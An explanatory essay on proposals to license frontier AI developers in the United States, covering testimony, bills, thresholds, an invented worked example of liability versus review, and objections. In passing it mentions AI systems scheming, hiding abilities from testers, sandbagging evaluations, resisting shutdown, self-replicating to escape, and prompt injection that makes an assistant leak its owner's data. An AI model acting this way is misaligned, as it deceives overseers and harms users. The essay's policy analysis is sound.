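# Licensing Frontier AI Developers and the Objection That It Would Entrench Incumbents

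## What a license for AI developers would require

A license for AI developers would require a company to get a government agency's permission before building or releasing the most capable AI models. The proposals concern frontier developers, which are companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Senators and company heads began calling for such a license in 2023. Congress has not enacted one, but in the first week of December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would create one, the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.

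A license can attach at several points in the making of a model. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the work into three stages. First, a developer secures a data center with thousands of specialized chips, either its own or rented from a company such as Microsoft or Amazon. Second, it trains the model, which starts as a structure of random numbers. A vast amount of computation adjusts those numbers until the model can write software or pass the bar exam. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Salvador points out in *Certified Safe* (2024) that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that anyone who copies it has the model without paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train it. Third, the developer releases the model. Some developers keep the weights and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, and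 a model that anyone can download and run in this way is called an open-weight model.

### Permission before the act

A license permits an activity that the law otherwise forbids. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, uses this definition, which covers both operating a nuclear reactor and making a vaccine. The agency that issues the license can refuse it, which leaves the activity illegal. It can also set conditions, such as limiting the permission to a particular reactor with particular safety systems. And it can suspend or revoke the license if the holder breaks a condition or a new danger comes to light. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until they could be inspected.

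The timing of a license matters more than anything else about it. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavor, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the stock. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. Salvador thinks AI may now be where drugs were shortly before the 1937 disaster.

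Most other kinds of oversight let a company act without first getting approval. Under registration, a company gives an agency its name and some facts about its models, and the agency keeps a database. Guha and colleagues liken this to ticking a box, since no official weighs the case before the company goes ahead. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report information. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are disclosure rules. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), they rest on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, which are a company's written plans for handling dangerous models. In an audit, an independent examiner checks whether a company does what it claims or what a standard demands. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times's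 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Liability applies after harm has happened, when a court orders the company to pay for it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft House bill that would make lawsuits over AI harms easier to bring.

Licensing and registration can overlap. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, so Guha and colleagues count this process as licensing.

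A government power to stop a model is the hardest case to classify. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senate negotiators went further in September 2026. They wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Under either plan, a company could proceed unless the government intervened, whereas a license would require it to wait for approval. Salvador considers this a small difference, because a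 regulator that can force a recall already controls release decisions in practice. That is probably true for cautious companies, but the argument is less convincing on the burden of proof, which a license puts on the company and a blocking power would normally leave with the government.

### The company, the training run and the release

A developer license covers all of a company's work on models above some level of scale or capability. Model approval allows a company to either train or release one particular model. Suppose a fictional company, Dunmore, needs a developer license and then approval both to train a model and to release it. Most of the model approval procedure in this example comes from Salvador's blueprint, which adapts the FAA's method of certifying new aircraft designs and assigns the job to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

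Dunmore applies for the developer license first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) suggests what it might have to show: security good enough to protect its models from theft, a register of safety incidents, and a practice of assessing risks before each new training run. Dunmore files the documents, and inspectors compare them with what its staff actually do. None of these requirements concerns a particular model. Dunmore may not work on frontier models until it has the license. If the agency refuses, Dunmore can keep selling smaller models, fix what the inspectors objected to and apply again. Revoking the license later would halt all its frontier work at once, a penalty so severe that an agency might hesitate to use it.

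Once licensed, Dunmore reports how much computation it plans to use to train its next model. Because the figure exceeds 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold Salvador takes from a 2023 executive order, Dunmore must apply for permission to train. The application describes the model's design, training data, timetable and safety measures, and names the data centers, whose security the agency must also certify. Dunmore also predicts how well the model will perform at a series of checkpoints during training, with a margin of error and supporting evidence. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the reasoning. Training may start only after the agency has verified the forecast and the protections. If the agency cannot verify them, Dunmore must revise the plan or drop it.

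If a checkpoint result during training falls outside the forecast's margin, Dunmore must revise its later estimates, and must tighten security if the new ones are much higher. The board could order a pause if the model had matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving fast. A forecast that is too high commits Dunmore to protections it did not need, while one that is too low risks a pause.

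During those months Dunmore and the agency also agree on the requirements the finished model must meet before release, and on an experiment to test each one. After training, Dunmore runs the experiments and submits the results with a written argument that the model is safe. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling Dunmore in advance which ones. It may also add tests of its own. Customers can't use the model during this review. If the model fails a requirement, Dunmore can offer further evidence, change the model and redo much of the testing, or ask for approval of a narrower use to which the requirement does not apply. Salvador thinks companies may prefer the narrower use. If the model still falls short, Dunmore can't release it.

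The approval document lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Dunmore must then run periodic tests, report incidents to the agency and give inspectors access. After a bad inspection, the agency can fine Dunmore or suspend or revoke the approval.

Licensing could delay the release of new models. Salvador tries to limit the delay by having the regulator and the developer negotiate the requirements while the model trains. But the FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug, and in 2024 frontier developers were releasing a new generation of models every one to two years, so a review that long would have used up a large part of a model's commercial life. Updates add to the problem because developers often alter their models after release, and Guha and colleagues ask how large a change has to be before the company must apply again. The FDA has begun to answer that question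 for medical devices that use AI by letting the original approval cover some updates that the maker planned in advance.

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that requiring a license only at release would be enough, though it would be simpler and closer to what most hazardous industries have. A model can be stolen or leaked before release, and companies use new models internally and test them with hired outsiders well before launch. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cite nuclear power as a precedent for separate permissions: a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another license to run it. They would also require separate permission for releasing a model's weights and for selling access through a programming interface. A company that loses its license can switch off access to a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded,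 so the decision before release is nearly the only one that matters for an open-weight model.

### Thresholds

A threshold is the level above which a rule applies, and regulators could base it on any of several measures. Computing power is a popular choice because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an agency can verify it. Its drawback is that the same computing power produces more capability every year, and models shrink. Salvador notes that a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 with a fortieth as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training cost measures nearly the same thing in dollars and has the same drawback. A threshold based on revenue or the number of users can spare small companies. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham used sales and monthly users in a 2023 bill to license "dominant" platforms, but Guha and colleagues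 object that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. Measured capability is the closest of these to what regulators worry about, but it is the hardest to determine. Better prompts or added software tools can raise a model's capability above the threshold after an agency has tested it, and a developer could tune a model to do badly on the test.

### General gatekeeping and hazard-specific safeguards

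General gatekeeping controls a model because of its overall scale or capability, whatever harm the model might do. Dunmore had to apply because its model was large, whether or not anyone suspected it of wrongdoing. A hazard-specific safeguard targets one named danger and need not involve AI at all. Guha and colleagues give the example of biological weapons. Making a pathogen requires certain materials, wherever the instructions came from, so controls on those materials might achieve more than controls on models. Politicians often talk about AI in terms of particular hazards too. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, quotes no bill text, since none was public, but reports that Senator Ted Cruz described the Senate talks as being about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

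The main argument for a license depends on this distinction. Supporters say regulators cannot just write a rule for each danger and otherwise leave developers alone, because they cannot list a new model's dangers in advance. Larger models have sometimes shown new abilities that no one predicted. Salvador warns that a list of very precise requirements can miss something important while giving "an illusion of safety assurance."

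Supporters face a difficulty too, because an agency still has to test for something. Salvador's own procedure ends in a list of requirements. Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a good list for a model with no set purpose; a crash test works because engineers know what crashes look like. A general gate therefore still needs a list, but it also gives the agency a chance to react to surprises, by pausing a run that exceeds its forecast or adding a requirement that nobody had thought of when training began.

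### Objections

Opponents make four main objections. First, incumbent companies could bear the costs of licensing most easily and might come to steer the agency in their own interest (regulatory capture), so the license would protect them from new rivals. Second, enforcement would be expensive, because the agency would need scarce experts and would have to watch for developers who never applied. Third, a license might push development to countries that do not require one. Fourth, officials who can refuse a model because it is dangerous could abuse that discretion and refuse one because they dislike its developer.

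## Licensing proposals from Congress and AI company leaders since 2023

Congress has enacted none of the licensing proposals that senators, companies and campaigners have put forward since 2023. The 2023 proposals would have made developers wait for permission, but hardly anyone had worked out how this would operate. Later proposals were more precise, but most did not include a license. In 2025 two senators drafted a bill with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but it gave the government no way to refuse a dangerous model.

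### General licenses in 2023

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed AI licensing on May 16, 2023. Its witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the AI industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He also agreed that the agency licensing AI should be able to take a license away, even if that put a company out of business.

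Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency to license any work above a certain level of capability. Each model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape from the company's computers, and outside experts would audit the results. His proposal combines a developer license with something close to model approval, although Altman left open whether the agency or the auditors would make the final decision.

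Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set a licensing threshold was by the computing power that went into a model, though the figure might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on particular capabilities. When Ossoff asked for examples, he suggested a model that could manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents. The first would make a poor threshold, since almost any chatbot can change somebody's mind about something. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules.

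Altman didn't think the models of 2023 needed a licensing agency. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind the far more powerful systems that might follow, so his threshold would probably have been above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), recommended "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. This was a softer proposal, since a register of companies and models would have satisfied it. Two years later he asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down," as Fortune (2025) reported.

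Marcus wanted a review like the FDA's review of new drugs. Before releasing a product widely, a company would have to show scientifically qualified outsiders that its benefits outweighed its harms. He based the requirement on the number of people exposed, saying that for a product that would reach 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. He thought this required a cabinet-level organization, and he also favored an international agency.

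Marcus's and Altman's schemes would have covered different things. Marcus worried about Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. Someone outside OpenAI had built it within weeks of the company opening ChatGPT to outside tools. Marcus wanted an agency to ask about the cybersecurity risks before a release like that. Altman's license would probably not have covered Auto-GPT, because its maker had not trained a large model.

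Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, such as influencing elections. When Graham asked whether these tools should need a license, she said only that some potentially should. Hirono doubted that rules about uses would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She also couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something so vast.

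Microsoft endorsed Altman's call the following week in a white paper, *Governing AI*, and asked for a new regulator to run the scheme. The paper described the conditions in more detail than he had. A licensed developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have its own staff and outsiders test the model before release. There would be several checkpoints during this process, and monitoring would continue afterward. As a compromise on the licensing threshold, Microsoft proposed starting with computing power and switching to a test of capabilities once someone had designed a good one.

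Microsoft also wanted data centers to be licensed, which nobody had proposed at the hearing, because the sites that can train the most capable models are easier to police than software. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Operators could then check that developers held the right licenses, much as banks have to know their customers, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

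Microsoft had built the Iowa data center where OpenAI developed GPT-4, so it would have been an obvious early applicant for a license. In response to concern about its own position, Microsoft said developers could choose among several licensed operators and could qualify to run their own sites. These options would help a developer with billions of dollars more than a small one. Microsoft also offered to help governments set the threshold and the license requirements. Microsoft's paper contains no schedule of penalties.

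In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, published a legislative outline that began with a licensing requirement. The text, about 500 words long, appears in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), part of an online archive of AI laws and proposals. It would require licenses for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and for companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would issue the licenses. To hold one, a company would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents.

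The outline is vague about the license. Companies must "register" with the oversight body, which can audit those "seeking licenses," but the document does not explicitly let it refuse or revoke a license. The outline also sets no computing threshold. GPT-4 was the frontier in 2023, but a license requirement pegged to it would now cover many developers far from the frontier. The senators anticipated regulatory capture and wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. They left penalties to later legislation, but wanted companies held liable for harm through both the oversight body and private lawsuits.

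Microsoft also backed this license in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. The frontier AI bill that he and Hawley introduced in 2025 did not include the license.

### A license limited to named hazards

Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a license that would address only the worst dangers. In April 2024 they sent their plan to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group in a letter, which had no legal force. Senator Reed's office announced the plan in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

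AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are either general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would have to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. Reviewers could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Licenses would be tiered, so that a low-risk model could be released with its weights open to everyone, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report large purchases.

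The senators left Congress to choose whether the license would come from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments. The licensing body would also study unforeseen risks and report them to Congress, but it could not refuse a license because of them.

Critics who worry most about losing control of AI thought this left out the main danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies such risks, praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), but argued that a highly capable autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. A rule about weapons doesn't cover that case. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a much broader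 scheme for the United States, in which a regulator would license frontier developers before, during and after development and prohibit certain capabilities, including unauthorized replication and autonomous self-improvement. There would be three tiers of license, and ControlAI's version for other countries applies them above set levels of computing power.

In December 2024, Romney and his colleagues, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned the plan into a bill that kept their narrow list but dropped the license. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with the power to prohibit a model's release. If Dunmore, the fictional company from the first section, had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have had to run the office's standard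 evaluation and submit the results with a notice that it meant to release the model. The evaluation would have measured how much the model added to a person's existing ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat.

The office could then start a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it did not start one, Dunmore could release the model. The bill does not expressly require Dunmore to hold the model back during a review, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue regulations on timing. To stop the release, the office would have to determine that the model posed one of the named risks to national security and lacked enough protection against it. Dunmore would get an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary, with another 90 days for each.

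Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have been imprisoned for up to ten years, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The office would have had a budget of $50 million. If Dunmore's model had shown signs of resisting shutdown, officials could have prohibited its release only if they could connect this to one of the listed threats. The bill did not let them require tests for other dangers.

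The bill's opening pages also express the view that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. The bill does not exempt small companies whose models cross the threshold, though small companies were unlikely to train models that large in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had drafted its own model bill that relied on permits. Its *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* welcomed the senators' bill as the first federal bill with robust oversight of frontier systems. The senators introduced this bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

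### Compulsory testing without a veto

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is almost the reverse of Romney's because it covers many dangers but gives the government no power to act on what it finds. The dangers include loss of control, "scheming" (an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it), threats to critical infrastructure, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market.

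The bill would require developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data, weights and other details on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation, an amount that was the maximum daily fine in Romney's bill.

Under the bill, a company that cooperated with the tests could release its model whatever they found. If the department's experts caught Dunmore's model hiding its abilities, Dunmore would receive a formal report and recommendations for containing the model, but it could still release the model the next day. A bad report might deter it, since a court could later ask why it had gone ahead.

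Hawley and Blumenthal treated the program as a way to collect evidence for later rules. The department would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements it recommended. It would also have to develop options, up to nationalization, for responding if AI that outperformed humans in most domains seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to vote on the change, which could be slow. The bill had not been enacted as of February 2026, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

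### Blocking a model on set grounds

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to stop a model. He also defended his company's earlier preference for disclosure rules. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so binding rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity, whereas supporters of a general license would have acted before such risks were demonstrated.

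Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would undergo mandatory testing by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favoritism, and he thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

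The aviation comparison makes Amodei's plan sound stricter than it is. An aircraft maker has to wait for the FAA to certify a new design. Under the plan, a developer would have to submit its model for testing but could apparently release it afterward unless the government stepped in.

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the legislative proposal published with the essay, is more cautious. It would cover a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations only if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the Senate bills, but the financial test exempts smaller companies. If Dunmore trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $200 million and spent $700 million on research, both Senate bills would cover it but Anthropic's plan would not.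 This exemption makes it easier for smaller companies to compete, but it would leave some developers of dangerous models uncovered if those models became cheap to train. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

Covered companies would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. They would report on their models' risks at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Each would regularly bring in an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

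Anthropic sets out options for blocking a model but doesn't commit to one. In its main version, an agency could act if the reports or evaluations were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from one of the four named dangers. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The fourth ground refers to models "as deployed," which suggests the agency would often step in after a release.

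Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. Congress could require it to seek every remedy in court, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risks. Under the second limit, officials who disagreed with a reassuring evaluation could act only if they found fault with the evaluator or the process. This would protect companies from arbitrary refusals but remove much of the judgment that supporters of licensing want regulators to have. The framework suggests licensing evaluators, but not developers. OpenAI's plan from the same month is weaker on this point because its evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

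### The bills of late 2026

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act does propose a license in the strict sense. Schiff will have to reintroduce the bill, however, unless both houses pass it before a new Congress convenes in January 2027.

None of Representative Lieu's bill, the plans in the stalled Senate talks or the Great American AI Act would require a license. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but said that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills have also failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have passed. Fortune (2026) reported that critics say the Trump administration, which issued an executive order on AI in June 2026, has built something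 like a licensing regime without legislation.

The table compares the main proposals up to June 2026.

| Proposal | Object | Threshold | Agency | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | License for developers, plus tests of each model | Capability, or computing power as the easier measure | New agency | Testimony only |
| Marcus, May 2023 | Safety review before wide release | Number of people exposed | New cabinet-level organization | Testimony only |
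| Microsoft, May 2023 | Licenses for powerful models and for data centers | Computing power at first, capability later | New regulator | White paper only |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | License for developers of general-purpose or high-risk models | None in numbers; GPT-4 as an example | Independent oversight body | Not enacted |
| Romney and colleagues, April 2024 | License to release a model, based on four hazards | 10²⁶ operations | Left to Congress | Became a bill without the license |
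| Romney and colleagues, December 2024 | No license; power to prohibit a release | 10²⁶ operations | New office in the Commerce Department | Defunct |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | No license; compulsory testing | 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Not enacted |
| ControlAI, undated | Three tiers of license for frontier AI | Computing power | New regulator | Advocacy brief only |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No license for developers; options for blocking models | 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Unspecified agency | Not enacted |

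## The case for a license as protection against unforeseen hazards

Supporters of a license expect the most capable models to pose some dangers that nobody has thought of yet, so they want officials to examine these models before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the fullest early version of this argument in 2023. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper described three problems that set frontier models apart from most other software: unexpected capabilities, unreliable safeguards and rapid spread.

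### Three reasons to act before release

As developers add computing power and data, a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen such jumps in arithmetic, in unscrambling words and in answering questions in Farsi. Some critics doubt that the jumps are real. *Certified Safe* replies that they matter in practice because nobody tests models often or thoroughly enough to predict every new skill.

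A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody could test them all. It can also gain skills after release. For example, users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. If the law requires no testing before release, a customer may be the first to find a dangerous skill.

Safeguards can also fail. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that trick an AI assistant into sending out its owner's private data. Developers can't just remove the dangerous skills, because many of them are also useful. A model that writes good advertising copy, for example, can also write propaganda. And a safeguard against a known danger may do nothing about one the developer hasn't noticed. A review before release would let officials ask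 for evidence that the safeguards work before millions of people can attack them. Many AI rules instead cover particular users, such as police forces or power companies, but criminals and hostile governments will not report to a regulator.

Models also spread, and fining the developer afterward does not remove the copies. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Even when a developer kept its weights secret, competitors often matched its results within one or two years. Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one.

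Anderljung and colleagues worried most about the three problems occurring together. A developer might release a model with a skill the developer had failed to detect. The model's safeguards would not cover that skill, and criminals might have copies of the model before anyone discovered the skill.

Despite their argument for licensing, they offered it as only one option alongside fines and other penalties, and thought it could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. They would reserve it for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They also warned that companies could capture the regulator.

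### Dangers missing from the list

The same reasoning counts against laws that name particular hazards. Suppose Congress required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a year later officials learned that a new model could crash the stock market if many traders used it at once. Officials would have no power under that law to hold the model back unless Congress amended the law. A license required for models above a certain scale would still cover the new model, and the agency could add a requirement about trading.

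Aircraft certification already works this way. A new design must meet standard federal rules, plus "special conditions" that the FAA adds for any unusual feature. The Airbus A380 had 32, including one for the stairs between its decks. *Certified Safe* proposes that an AI agency do the same. If tests during training showed that a model would be able to use the internet on its own, the agency could require it to obey websites' notices about which pages automated programs may visit.

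Lists of AI hazards have changed. Anthropic's 2026 plan included loss of control, which Senator Romney's group had left out in 2024. This is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because *Frontier AI Regulation* had already listed evasion of human control among its examples in 2023, so the senators left out a known danger. A general license might also help in such cases by letting officials act on a hazard that Congress had passed over, though it is less obvious that they should.

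A law can also be broad without requiring a license. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level duties, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, because detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. A duty that broad would apply to a hazard nobody had foreseen. But it would leave companies less certain of what they had to do and would cost more to enforce, so regulators and outside experts would need to watch closely how each company complied. The argument from incomplete lists therefore supports a broad law but doesn't establish that companies should wait for permission. Supporters of a license need a further reason to think that penalties after the fact would come too late.

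### Harm that a company could not pay for

Economists have a standard account of when penalties after the fact are enough. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it often knows more about its own product than officials do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

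Developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to rely on liability. But for the worst AI risks, the chances that a developer could not cover the harm and that it would never be sued both seem high, which favors regulation. An epidemic could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, and its victims might never learn which model, if any, had helped the person who started it. Anderljung and colleagues apply this reasoning in proposing to regulate only the development of models that could cause harm too serious for later remedies to be sufficient.

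*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) presents a mathematical model in which regulators make mistakes because they lack perfect information, and companies take too little care because they may not have to pay in full for the harm they cause. The best policy in the model generally combines regulation with liability rather than relying on regulation alone. Regulation in this sense could also mean a safety standard backed by inspections, with no license.

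Companies might have their own reason to want rules in advance. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or inventing things. They suggest that the government could assess how risky companies are beforehand and set safety standards. A company that met the standards would face smaller penalties in some situations and no liability in others. For AI, this would weaken the deterrent that Shavell's combined policy relies on.

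### A worked example

Suppose that Dunmore, the fictional company from the first section, has finished training a model. Every number in the table is invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous (*p*) | 1% |
| Loss if Dunmore releases a dangerous model (*L*) | $500 billion |
| Share of dangerous models that a review catches (*d*) | 60% |
| Share of safe models that a review wrongly holds back (*f*) | 10% |
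| Cost of delay for each safe model held back (*C*) | $4 billion |
| Most that Dunmore could pay in damages (*A*) | $50 billion |

On average, a review prevents losses of *p* × *d* × *L*, which is 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 billion, or $3 billion. The delays it causes cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*, which is 0.99 × 0.1 × $4 billion, or about $0.4 billion. The public gains about $2.6 billion from the review, not counting the agency's own budget.

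Without a license, Dunmore would face only the threat of lawsuits. It could run the same review itself, equally well, and would bear the whole cost of any delay. The review would still cost it about $0.4 billion on average. But Dunmore can't lose more than $50 billion, so the review would save it only 0.01 × 0.6 × $50 billion, or $0.3 billion. Dunmore is therefore better off skipping the review, even though that leaves the public much worse off. Here a license works better than liability because it forces Dunmore to run a worthwhile review that the threat of lawsuits would not.

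If Dunmore could pay the full $500 billion, the review would save it $3 billion, and it would do the review even if no license required it. The review would break even if Dunmore could pay about $66 billion, or twice that if victims had only an even chance of winning in court. The choice between a license and liability therefore depends on how much the company would expect to pay after a disaster. The argument for a license is strong for a startup with a powerful model and weaker for Google, which could pay $66 billion, although even Google would take too little care over a disaster that cost more than the whole company is worth.

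Whether the review is worth having depends on the other numbers. If the rest stay the same, the review does more harm than good when fewer than about one model in 750 is dangerous, or when it catches fewer than 8% of the dangerous ones. Opponents can reasonably object that nobody has measured how likely a model is to be dangerous. Supporters can answer that the possible loss is so large that even a poor review would do more good than harm. That answer works for dangers the reviewers are looking for, but catching even 8% of the dangers nobody has imagined might be much harder.

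### Whether reviewers can find what they are not looking for

An agency can only test for a hazard that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that tests for frontier AI are good enough yet to base approval decisions on. Drug regulators know roughly where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have long experience measuring the damage. Some regulators can even set a numerical limit on risk. The FAA requires that certain hazards of a commercial space launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a new AI model.

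The usual way to search for AI dangers is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red teams favor scenarios people have already imagined. They compare the method to the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If testers can miss the severity of a danger as familiar as falling house prices, a general instruction to look for unfamiliar dangers may not achieve much.

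*Certified Safe* concedes much of this. Salvador thinks the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements may be the most serious challenge to the scheme. Regulators may assume that nothing can be much worse than the harms they have already seen, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem. Dangers that look manageable one at a time may also combine. The scheme's best instrument for catching surprises is the forecast of a model's performance during training. Developers can estimate many skills from a model's overall error rate, but this method may miss a skill that appears suddenly.

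People might discover some dangers only by using a model. Dario Amodei, whom Anderljung and colleagues quote, has said that a developer must "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the nonsense word "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. This is a problem for supporters of a license, because ordinary use is one of the best ways to find surprises and a license delays it.

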